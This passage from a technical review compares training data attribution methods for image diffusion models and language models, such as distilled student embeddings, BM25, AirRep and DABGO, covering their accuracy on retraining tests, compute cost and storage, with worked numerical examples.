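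Covert and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each CIFAR-10 training image contributed to a classifier's accuracy. Very rough estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, while a student model trained on them reached 0.81. The reference values came from running the same kind of estimator for much longer, so the experiment shows that a student can remove random error, but not that it can correct a flawed method. In a separate experiment on which parts of an image mattered to a classifier, a student trained on a biased estimator did poorly.

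TIDE could benefit in the same way. Each score it learns from uses one noise draw, but its training covers many draws. TID averaged only 32 in the removal test. However, this advantage should also have helped on ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO, where TIDE lost to TID. Covert and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the student minimises squared error, whereas TIDE uses a ranking loss.

The AUC may also understate the loss of accuracy, because it does not measure how much each image changes. On ArtBench-10, TIDE kept 90% of TID's advantage over an AUC of 0.5. However, the similarity between the original and regenerated images fell by an average of 13.7% when TIDE chose which examples to remove, compared with 19.3% for TID and 2–3% for random removal. By that measure, TIDE kept about two-thirds of TID's advantage over random removal.

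### Simulating each training example in advance

Another way to do the expensive work early is to store the effect of each training example on the model, without training a student at all. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, start from the trained model and make two altered copies for each example. Both copies continue training for a number of steps, one with slightly more weight on the example and the other with slightly less. To attribute a query, the method runs it through both copies and computes

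score(q, z) = [f(q, θ₊) − f(q, θ₋)] / (2ε/N),

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, ε is the fraction by which the example's weight changed, and N is the number of training examples.

We can try this on the model that learns the mean of 1, 2 and 6. Giving the 6 a tenth more weight moves the mean from 3 to 3.097, and giving it a tenth less moves it to 2.897. For the query 5, the losses are 1.811 and 2.212, so the score is (1.811 − 2.212) / (0.2/3) ≈ −6.02. Dividing by −3 predicts that removing the 6 would increase the loss by 2.01. The influence function predicted 2.00 and the true increase was 4.13, so the method accurately reproduces the influence function, including its large error.

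The extra training steps replace the inverse curvature matrix. If the loss has a curvature of 1 and the step size is 0.1, the model covers 65% of the distance to its new minimum in 10 steps and 99.5% in 50. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, it covers only 5% in 50 steps, so the number of steps matters. In Ma and Nyarko's experiments, accuracy rose quickly up to about 200 steps, then levelled off. Large steps eventually made the results worse.

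The method achieved an LDS of 0.49 on a network with about 110,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. This matched or exceeded the scores of the other methods in the benchmark, including TRAK. The method's correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only 0.022, although randomness between training runs makes that test hard for any method.

These results provide little evidence about image generators, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger. For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model with 35.7 million weights, storing two altered copies for each of the 50,000 training images would take about 14 terabytes. Storing one copy and reversing its changes to approximate the other would halve that. Either way, each query needs two forward passes per training image at every noise level. With 100 noise levels, that is 10 million forward passes, about as many as unlearning methods need.

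The approach is more practical when there are few sources to credit. Ma and Nyarko give the example of compensating a publisher whose articles helped train a language model. With 100 publishers, a query would need only 200 forward passes. But removing all of a publisher's articles could be far too large a change for a first-order estimate.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping subsets of a language model's training data to avoid simulating every example. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then measures how each adjustment changes the model's prediction for a query, and looks for a small set of examples that could explain all the changes. In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million examples.

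This works only if few examples matter to each query. According to Dagli and colleagues' analysis, the number of subsets needed is proportional to k · log(n/k), where k is the number of influential examples and n is the size of the training set. The expression equals about 617 for 50 influential examples, but about 39,000 for 5,000. If influence is spread widely in large training sets, as Dai and Gifford's experiments with images suggest, the method would need far more subsets. The adjustments also come from making the existing model better at predicting the examples in each subset, not from retraining, so their accuracy depends on how well this imitates real training.

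### Inherited errors and missing magnitudes

A student inherits its teacher's systematic errors, and a good match between student and teacher makes those errors harder to notice. For example, a student that perfectly copied the rankings from Serrà and colleagues' version of AbU would be barely better than random. A student can instead learn from the results of retraining, as AirRep does for language models with thousands of small training runs.

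Students that learn only ranks also lose information about how much each training example influenced the sample. Suppose the teacher gives three training images scores of 9, 1 and 0 for one query, and 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 for another. The first query depends mostly on one image and the second on all three about equally, but both produce the labels 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A platform could use the student to rank artists, but not to decide how to divide a payment among them.

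Training the student on the teacher's actual scores might solve this, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave a mean average precision of only 0.009, compared with 0.724 for the student trained on ranks. TIDE has the same limitation because its loss uses only differences between similarities for the same query. Adding a constant to all of a query's similarities would leave the loss unchanged, so a similarity of 0.8 for one query does not necessarily mean more influence than 0.6 for another.

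### What happens when the model changes?

Liu and colleagues note that TIDE is specific to the model and dataset used to train it. A new version of the generator has different activations, so its owner would have to embed the whole training set again and probably retrain the student. Fast Data Attribution can still process images from a new generator, because its student needs only a picture and a caption, but its rankings would still imitate those AbU+ produced for the old generator.

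Some of those rankings may still be useful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes experiments that used influence rankings from a small language model to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models. The borrowed rankings sometimes had a weaker effect than rankings from the models themselves, and sometimes a stronger one. This suggests a student could partly transfer to a new model, but it would need testing each time. The training run could matter too, since Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings from different runs of the same small language model.

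Adding new training images looks easier, because the existing student can embed them without further training. But it may miss their influence if they differ from the images it was trained on. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) distilled a gradient method for language models and found that accuracy dropped significantly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The paper did not test whether brief further training would fix this.

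The old embeddings can mislead even when new training images resemble existing ones. If the owner adds near-copies of a picture and retrains the generator, the picture may matter less, but Fast Data Attribution, like CLIP, would give it the same score. Its Fast Data Attribution score would not reflect the change until someone trained a new student.

Frequent updates also make it harder to save enough computation to offset the initial setup. On MS-COCO, Fast Data Attribution uses less total computation than AbU+ only after about 600 queries. For Stable Diffusion, where AbU+ takes 15 hours to rank 100,000 candidates, this takes about 1,000 queries. A popular image service would reach either number quickly, but a researcher who wants to examine a few images from each new model would do better to run AbU+ directly.

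Training the generator already involves computing gradients, so saving them could reduce the computation needed for updates. *Traceprop* (2026) introduces a way to store compressed gradients for each example during training, without another pass through the data. Liu and colleagues suggest using gradients from training to teach the student with almost no extra computation. But gradients saved early in training describe a model that has since changed, so they may be a poor guide to influence in the finished one.

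## Do gradient-free methods work for language models?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and its loss on a passage is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually follow. This calculation has no random noise, so one forward pass measures the loss on a whole passage, whereas the diffusion methods average over many noise draws per image. We can also attribute a single token, such as the answer to a question, instead of the whole output.

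Text tends to repeat facts, so dozens of articles in a training set might mention that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Each supports the answer "Warsaw", but removing any one would probably change nothing, just as removing one of Murata and colleagues' twinned cartoon characters changed little. Finding a passage that supports an output is therefore a different task from finding one that changed the model. A passage can also change the model without sharing any words with the output. For example, training on refusals of dangerous requests can teach a model to refuse a request on a topic none of the examples mentioned.

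### Words, meanings and hidden states

The simplest retrieval method for text is BM25, a search-engine formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use this version:

BM25(q, d) = Σ over words w in q of IDF(w) · c / (c + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length(d) / average length)),

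IDF(w) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Here c is the number of times the word appears in document d, n is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the total number of documents. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops mattering, and b controls the penalty for long documents.

Suppose that 50 of 100,000 documents contain "Warsaw" and 90,000 contain "the". The IDF is 7.59 for "Warsaw" and 0.11 for "the". With k₁ = 1.2, a document of average length gets 3.45 points for one "Warsaw" but 0.09 for ten occurrences of "the". Ten occurrences of "Warsaw" would get 6.78 points, about twice as many as one. Rare words therefore affect the ranking much more than common ones.

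Unlike BM25, text embeddings can match "doctor" with "physician", because their encoders learn from pairs of texts with related meanings. They play the role that CLIP and DINO play for images, and like BM25 they never use the language model under study. A third option is to run that model on the training example and the generated sample, then compare its hidden states (internal activations). This requires the model's weights but only forward passes. Hidden-state similarity measures influence exactly for the one-step update to a linear readout described earlier, but language models are not trained that way.

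### Finding the documents that state a fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compared several of these methods using facts they had invented so that the model could not have learned them elsewhere. In one task, they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on documents about made-up functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. They then asked the model for a function's output in a format that none of those documents used. If N documents described the function, a method's score was the fraction of those documents that appeared in its top N results.

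BM25 did well throughout, while similarity between final-layer hidden states did badly. Some gradient methods started well but got worse as facts were repeated. With one document per function, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time, but with 50 documents per function its score fell below 10%. Influence functions with EK-FAC curvature fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, documents that copied the query's format but described an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 still did well because the function's name is a rare word that the distractors don't contain.

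This test favours BM25 because every relevant document contains a distinctive word from the query. It also measures whether a document supports a fact, not how much influence that single document had, so all 50 documents that teach the fact count as correct.

The gradient methods' failures turned out to be partly fixable. A standard gradient score combines contributions from every token in a document, but only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also shrinks the contribution of exactly those tokens once the model has learned them. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

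gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p)).

When a token has probability p = 0.99, the gradient of its log-probability is a hundredth of the gradient of its log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per function and distractors, these two changes raised the score of a plain product of gradients from 1% to 100%.

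The log-odds gradient also helped in a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured the drop in its factual accuracy. When they removed the most documents, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased it from 30% to 46%.

Earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether BM25 beats gradient methods. Yu and colleagues point out that those benchmarks differed in their documents, queries and tasks, so the reason for the disagreement was unclear. Their own results suggest that BM25's advantage depends on distinctive words in the query, and that some of the gradient methods it beat used an unsuitable loss.

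### How often do word overlap and influence agree?

Open-ended text has no list of correct sources, so Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with influence functions. They had six small language models complete 100 prompts, then ranked 100,000 training documents for each completion with both methods. For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of only 0.1 documents, so BM25 detects some of what influence functions detect. But most of the documents in the two lists differed, and agreement ranged from almost complete on some queries to none on others.

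For a completion about opening locked doors, BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant one about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. Influence functions ranked it 9,772nd.

Anders and colleagues propose using BM25 to make a shortlist and influence functions to reorder it, but their results suggest the shortlist could miss many influential documents. For OLMo2-1B, BM25's top 20,000 documents, a fifth of the data, contained only about 65% of the 100 most influential ones. BM25 separated the top 100 influential documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.63. Influence functions separated BM25's top documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83, but the shortlist's quality depends on how well BM25 finds influential documents, which this second test doesn't measure.

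The experiment involved no retraining, so it does not establish which ranking is more accurate. One comparison gives some indirect evidence for word overlap. A plain product of gradients shared only 1% of its top 100 with BM25, compared with 11% when the researchers included the curvature. If including the curvature makes the estimates of influence more accurate, as they expect, then more accurate estimates agree more with BM25. But a method could also agree more with BM25 because it favours rare words for reasons unrelated to influence.

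### Learning from 10,000 training runs

AirRep, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trains a text encoder to predict the results of retraining. The image methods Fast Data Attribution and TIDE also learn an embedding for attribution, but they copy the rankings of another attribution method. AirRep learns from measured losses:

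1. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000.
2. Fine-tune a language model with half a billion weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset.
3. Measure each fine-tuned model's loss on 10,000 other examples.
4. Repeat with 100 different pools, for 10,000 fine-tuning runs in total.
5. Train the encoder so that, for each test example, subsets that led to a lower loss get a higher score.

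Because training is random, a small difference in loss between two subsets may be due to chance. AirRep ignores pairs whose standardised losses differ by less than 0.1 and gives more weight to larger differences, up to a limit.

To score a whole subset S, AirRep combines its examples using attention pooling:

score(q, S) = Σ αᵢ · sᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(|sᵢ|) / Σ exp(|sⱼ|),

where sᵢ is the inner product of the embeddings of the query and example i. Suppose three examples have inner products of 2, 0 and 0. A plain average would be 0.67, but attention pooling gives the first example 79% of the weight, for a score of 1.57. If the inner products were 2, 0 and −2, the first and last would get equal weight and cancel out. The absolute value allows a strongly harmful example to count as much as a strongly helpful one, while the many irrelevant examples count for less.

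Sun and colleagues tested AirRep with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), using 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with responses, and SafeRLHF contains safe and harmful responses. The strongest gradient method in the comparison was LoGra, an influence function that shortens its gradients. The table gives LDS multiplied by 100.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
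|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Hidden states | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Text embeddings (GTE-Small) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| LoGra | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

TF-IDF, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words. TF-IDF and the text embeddings roughly matched LoGra on SafeRLHF, probably because harmful content is easy to recognise from its words. On the other three datasets, the text embeddings averaged only 1.3, so ordinary similarity barely predicted which subsets would help. AirRep started from those embeddings, so nearly all of its accuracy came from its training.

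AirRep's lead over LoGra is harder to interpret. With plain averaging instead of attention pooling, AirRep's mean score was 19.8, only slightly above LoGra's 18.5. Most of the lead therefore came from better predictions for groups of examples, which matter less to someone who wants a ranked list of documents. AirRep was also trained on the same kind of task that LDS measures, with subsets of the same size, while LoGra was not. This overlap matters less in a data-selection test, where models trained on AirRep's 1,000 highest-ranked examples for a FLAN task did about as well as models trained on the gradient methods' top 1,000.

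Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than LoGra at its most accurate setting and stores 384 numbers per document instead of 18,432. It attributes a query without gradients or retraining, but its accuracy depends on using both beforehand. Building it required 10,000 fine-tuning runs, which took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took another 5 hours, for a total of about 200 GPU-hours.

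This work may not have to be repeated for every model. Encoders trained on results from the half-billion-weight model also predicted the behaviour of Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, about as well as the best gradient methods did. They beat LoGra on a Llama model with about a billion weights. A version trained on about 1% of the data still outperformed a smaller version of LoGra. Even if it were retrained for each task, it would take less total computation than that version of LoGra beyond about 475,000 documents.

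All of these tests involved fine-tuning on small datasets. Nobody could repeat a large language model's original training run 10,000 times, and it is unclear whether an encoder trained on short fine-tuning runs would predict what a model learned from months of pretraining. The encoder is also limited by the kinds of text in its training data. AirRep was less accurate than the untrained embeddings at matching SafeRLHF examples by safety label (87% against 91%), probably because its training data contained no harmful text.

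### The tail-patch test

Some researchers also evaluate these methods without retraining the model from scratch. They train it a little more on the documents a method has chosen and test what changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare BM25, the text-embedding model Gecko, the gradient method TrackStar, and their own method, DABGO.

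DABGO extends the unlearning approach from images to open-ended text. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to fit the generated text better and another for ten steps to fit it worse. It then scores each training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Each query needs its own gradient steps, so DABGO is not gradient-free, but scoring the training passages takes only forward passes. Every query requires two passes over the entire training set, which the researchers acknowledge is impractical for large commercial models.

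The tail-patch test takes a method's top k passages, trains the finished model on them for a single step, and measures the relative change in the probability of the generated text:

tail-patch score = |p(after) − p(before)| / p(before).

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on Project Gutenberg books. The table gives the average percentage change using each method's top passage and then its top 20.

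| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 / top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 / top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 / 8.9 | 42.9 / 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 / 68.3 | 75.7 / 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 / 14.5 | 127.5 / 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 / 10.3 | 61.7 / 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 / 76.7 | 98.3 / 470.7 |

BM25 had the highest score for a single Wikipedia passage and stayed close to DABGO after that. It did much worse on the Gutenberg books, where the generated texts continued a story in an author's style and had fewer distinctive words to match. For a first-person account of a battle, BM25's top choice was a scene of people smoking at a performance, while DABGO and Gecko both found battle scenes from the book that supplied the prompt.

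The tail-patch test is much weaker evidence than retraining because it measures what more training on a passage would do now, not what the model would have been like without it. A passage that repeats a phrase from the output could score highly even if the model had learned the phrase elsewhere, and a newly written passage that was never in the training data could score just as well. A single training step also leaves out how training on the rest of the data would alter the passage's effect. Accounting for this changed the rankings almost completely in Li and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression.

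DABGO also has a built-in advantage on this test. It measures how training on the query changes the loss on a passage, and the tail-patch test measures the reverse. The two are nearly the same quantity, by the symmetry behind unlearning methods, apart from how DABGO rescales its steps. The size of the scores is also hard to interpret, because a fall in probability counts for at most 100% while a rise has no limit. An average of 471% must therefore come mostly from rises and may reflect a few extreme queries.

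Berdoz and colleagues checked their results by retraining, but only for four samples of text generated by the Gutenberg model. For each sample, they removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO consistently increased the loss on the sample more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This supports DABGO, but four samples from one small model are too few to establish a general ranking. The training passages also overlapped by half, so most of the text appeared in two passages. Removing one passage could therefore leave all of its words in its neighbours, which would hide some of its influence.

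The retraining evidence on language models is stronger for gradient methods, though it comes from a narrow setting. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) continued training GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one passage. The best gradient method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes in loss on other text. The run lasted only 16 steps, and each repeat followed the original run except for the missing passage. The comparison included no similarity methods, so we don't know how BM25 or text embeddings would have done.

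### Which methods can replace each other?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, hidden states and attention patterns, text embeddings, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and applied every method to 1,000 documents per model. They measured agreement in three ways:

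- **Representational alignment:** whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another.
- **Functional alignment:** whether two methods rank the training documents in the same order for a query.
- **Cross-method predictability:** whether the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which of them the other method ranks higher.

Methods usually organised the documents in similar ways only if they belonged to the same family. Rank correlations between gradient methods and text embeddings were negligible. Predictability, for which guessing would give 50%, was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, only the pair of word overlap and text embeddings exceeded 65%. These patterns varied little across language models. A low-compute method that never uses gradients is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient method, though two low-compute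 methods can partly replace each other.

The researchers' examples suggest why. BM25 often matched documents because they repeated the same instructions or began with the same description of an imaginary person. Text embeddings found documents on related topics. Gradients more often grouped documents by the behaviour they taught, such as breaking a maths problem into steps. Gradients, hidden states and text embeddings sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about when a model's knowledge ends. The two have no topic in common, but both teach the model something other than how to solve a task. An attribution method for instruction-following needs to detect this kind of resemblance, and it can't do so from word overlap.

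Schoenegger and Roth also found that plain gradient similarity and influence functions had high predictability but almost no average rank correlation. They suggest that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing about the full ranking, and that this may explain why different methods often do equally well in practice. But their test drew pairs at random from the full ranking, so the two measures should nearly coincide for any one query. The difference probably arises because they measured predictability by fitting a separate model for each query. That model could learn to reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would score 100%. High predictability with no average correlation most likely means that the methods agreed on some queries and reversed each other on others, and someone using one method in place of the other would not know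 which queries had reversed rankings.

Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a shortlist with a method from the same family as the one that will reorder it. Anders and colleagues instead suggest combining BM25 with influence functions, but the low recall of BM25's shortlists supports Schoenegger and Roth's advice. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models either, so their study can't establish which family is right when two disagree.

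### Similarity as provenance

Systems that trace text through very large training sets rely on similarity because nothing else is fast enough. OLMoTrace (Anders and colleagues) searches the several trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 2 models for exact matches with an output and ranks the results with BM25. Its developers checked this ranking against human judgements of whether the documents were on the same topic. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model built to be easier to interpret, which can attribute any group of generated tokens to training data. They propose diagnosing an output, using theמodel to "retrieve similar training data", and then correcting the behaviour by adjusting the model's internal concepts.

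These results are useful as provenance, a record of what the training data contained. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model had access to a text, which may be all a copyright holder needs to begin a complaint. Such a match can also help a developer notice that a false statement appears in the training data. But if 200 other documents contain the same statement, deleting the one the search returned will probably not correct the model.

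## How do the methods compare in accuracy, speed and storage?

Two sets of removal tests, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, cover enough families of methods to allow a comparison. We can't merge their results into one ranking, because the two groups trained different models, removed different numbers of images and defined change differently. Only DINO similarity and D-TRAK appear in both benchmark tables below. On MS-COCO, D-TRAK did better than DINO in one test and slightly worse in the other.

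The groups also used different versions of DINO. Wang and colleagues used the original for their main comparison, while Liu and colleagues used its successor, DINOv2. When Wang and colleagues tried DINOv2, removing the training examples it selected raised the loss barely more than removing random ones. In Liu and colleagues' test on MS-COCO, DINOv2 did about as well as DAS, a gradient method that takes thousands of times longer to prepare.

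### Loss after removing 500 images

The first table shows results on MS-COCO after Wang and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked images for each query. The tuned embedding is the student model they distilled from AbU+. The last column gives each method's effect beyond that of random removal, as a share of the same figure for AbU+.

| Method | Time per query | Storage | Rise in loss × 1,000 | Share of AbU+'s effect |
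|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | | | 3.51 | 0% |
| DINO | 11.6 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 54% |
| Tuned embedding | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 76% |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 83% |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 72% |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 100% |

The tuned embedding is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and 440,000 times faster than AbU+. The rises in loss for the tuned embedding, D-TRAK and TRAK are too close to separate, given standard errors of around 0.15. When the researchers removed 4,000 images instead of 500, TRAK fell behind, with 50% of AbU+'s effect, compared with 63% for DINO, 81% for the tuned embedding and 85% for D-TRAK.

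The tuned embedding does less well on the regenerated pictures. With 500 images removed, its effect on the mean squared pixel difference, again measured beyond that of random removal, was about 45% of AbU+'s. The figure was 27% for DINO and 114% for D-TRAK. These percentages have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the student learned more about the teacher's effect on the loss than about its effect on the picture.

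### Change in the regenerated image

Liu and colleagues report the AUC, which is how often a targeted removal changes an image more than a random removal does. Suppose targeted removals produce changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and random removals produce changes of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The targeted change is larger in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. If the largest change were 5 instead of 0.5, the AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on which change in each pair is larger.

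The second table gives the mean AUC over the four measures of image similarity. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5, and the standard errors range from 0.007 to 0.035.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINOv2 | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
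| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, similarity search scores far below MUCS, TID and TIDE. On MS-COCO the gap nearly disappears, with DINOv2, DAS and MUCS level and TIDE only 0.017 ahead of DINOv2. TID scores highest, but its 0.052 lead over DINOv2 is only about one and a half times the combined standard error, assuming the two results are independent.

CLIP and DINOv2 search removed fewer distinct images than the other methods on ArtBench-10 but about as many on MS-COCO, which may explain some of the contrast between the datasets.

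Serrà and colleagues ran nearly the same test earlier, comparing CLIP, DINOv2, D-TRAK, DAS and MUCS on the same three datasets with the same type of model. Most of their mean AUCs were within about 0.04 of those in the table, but CLIP's on ArtBench-10 was 0.654 instead of 0.590. A lead of a few hundredths in one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Serrà and colleagues also combined methods by taking a weighted sum of their rankings. On MS-COCO, a combination of DINOv2, CLIP and caption similarity reached 0.755, almost the same as MUCS alone (0.757), and took less than a minute per query instead of 56.5 minutes. Adding MUCS to the combination raised the result to 0.801. On CIFAR-10, however, combining MUCS with the same similarity methods lowered its AUC from 0.897 to 0.713. The researchers based the weights on the methods' results on these same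 datasets, so the gain on MS-COCO may not carry over to a new one.

### Does measuring change with CLIP favour similarity search?

On MS-COCO, DINOv2 search has a higher AUC than TID when we measure change with CLIP alone (0.811 against 0.788), though the difference is within the margin of error. It has a lower AUC than TID on the average of all four measures (0.731 against 0.783). Switching from the average to CLIP alone raises the AUCs of both CLIP search and DINOv2 search on all three datasets, by between 0.019 and 0.095. It lowers the AUCs of most of the other methods and never raises one by more than 0.017.

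Sharing an encoder with the measure explains little of this advantage, because CLIP search gains only 0.012 to 0.015 more than DINOv2 search from the CLIP measure. TIDE also uses embeddings, but it gains nothing from the CLIP measure on any dataset. SSCD, the copy detector, compares images through embeddings too, yet it slightly lowers the results of CLIP and DINOv2 search on every dataset. Methods that choose images by their content seem to benefit when the measure also responds mainly to content.

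Wang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. After they removed the 4,000 images selected by each method, the CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated images fell to 0.627 for DINO and 0.644 for D-TRAK, so removing the DINO selection caused the larger change. By mean squared pixel difference, removing the D-TRAK selection changed the image more (0.078 against 0.059).

The CLIP results still come from retraining, so they show a real effect of the data. If a model retrained without skateboarding photographs can no longer draw a skateboard, those photographs mattered. But using CLIP as the only measure would miss much of what gradient methods find about colour, texture and layout. Without CLIP, the average on MS-COCO would be 0.704 for DINOv2 and 0.730 for DAS, so the two appear tied only when CLIP is included.

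### One-off cost, cache size and cost per query

Some methods do most of their computation once, before the first query, while others repeat it for each query or batch. The table gives Liu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, using one H100 GPU, and lists the computation that remains at query time for each method. The cache is the data a method stores between queries.

| Method | One-off time | Cache | Work for a new query |
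|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98 seconds | 0.10 GB | One pass through the encoder |
| DINOv2 | 18 seconds | 0.15 GB | One pass through the encoder |
| DAS | 18.1 hours | 3.3 GB | 100 backward passes |
| TIDE | 3.8 hours | 0.15 GB | 32 forward passes |
| TID | 1.7 hours | 2.4 GB | 1.6 million backward passes, shared by a batch of queries |
| MUCS | None | None | Fine-tuning, then about 5 million forward passes |

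TID stores only its curvature matrices, which take up 2.4 GB, because the gradient factors would take up about a petabyte, roughly 400,000 times as much. If a scoring pass takes about as long as the 1.7-hour pass that estimates the curvature, a batch of 20 queries takes about five minutes per query. Larger batches take less time per query, until the final comparisons account for most of the time.

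The table's 0.15 GB for TIDE covers one embedding of 768 numbers per image, but the AUCs above come from averaging similarities over 32 noise draws, each with its own embedding. Storing all 32 embeddings per image would take about 4.9 GB, more than DAS needs. Using a single draw changed TIDE's accuracy by less than the variation between seeds, so the smaller cache is probably good enough.

The same method can look fast or slow depending on whether its time per query includes one-off preparation. For DAS on MS-COCO, Serrà and colleagues report 113.9 minutes per query, while Liu and colleagues report a fraction of a second, plus 38.1 hours of one-off preparation. Serrà and colleagues used 20 queries in each run, and 38.1 hours divided by 20 is 114 minutes, so their figure is probably the preparation time spread over a small batch. MUCS takes 56.5 minutes per query on MS-COCO, so its total time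 is lower than that of DAS for up to 40 queries and higher after that.

Storage matters more as the training set grows. For the 400 million images of LAION-400M, storing one 768-number embedding per image would take about 1.2 terabytes. At the rates in the first table, D-TRAK would need about 100 terabytes and TRAK nearly a petabyte. AbU+ needs the same amount of storage however many images there are, but each query takes longer as the number grows.

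For video, computing even one gradient per clip is slow. Wu and colleagues needed about 54 seconds on an A100 GPU for one clip at one noise level, or 150 hours for 10,000 clips. DAS takes about 23 milliseconds for one MS-COCO image at one noise level, although on a faster GPU. Wu and colleagues compress each gradient from 1.4 billion numbers to 512, so the cache for all 10,000 clips is only about 20 megabytes. For each new query, computing the gradient takes about 54 seconds and ranking the clips takes 46 milliseconds.

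### When does distillation pay for itself?

The tuned embedding saves computation only if it handles enough queries to repay the cost of preparing it. To estimate the break-even point on MS-COCO, we assume that:

- AbU+ takes 2.28 GPU-hours for each query.
- The student's training set contains 5,000 example queries, and ranking 10,000 candidates for each takes 0.25 GPU-hours.
- Training the student takes 1 GPU-hour.
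- The student's later queries cost nothing, and the generator doesn't change.

The preparation then takes 5,000 × 0.25 + 1 = 1,251 GPU-hours. Dividing this by 2.28 gives a break-even point of about 550 queries, or just over 600 if we round to two hours per query. If AbU+ had ranked the whole training set for each example, the break-even point would have been 5,000 queries.

A smaller training set for the student would lower the break-even point. The times for 10,000 candidates and for the full training set imply that each query takes nearly four minutes, presumably for the unlearning step, plus about 0.07 seconds per candidate. Ranking a random fifth of each shortlist, which hardly reduced the student's accuracy, would therefore take about six minutes per example instead of 15. Preparation time would fall to about 500 GPU-hours and the break-even point to about 220 queries.

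Comparing distillation with full AbU+ overstates how much compute it saves, though. Someone who trusts the shortlist enough to train a student on it could instead run AbU+ on a shortlist for each real query, which takes 0.25 GPU-hours per query. The student uses less compute than that only after about 5,000 queries, because its training set has about that many examples and each takes as much compute as one shortlisted query.

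TIDE has a much lower threshold because its teacher scores images in batches. On MS-COCO, its preparation takes 10 hours, as long as MUCS takes for 11 queries. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 10 queries. Neither distilled method ever saves computation compared with CLIP or DINO, which need less from the start, so accuracy is the only reason to choose a distilled method over them.

### Attribution and the price of an image

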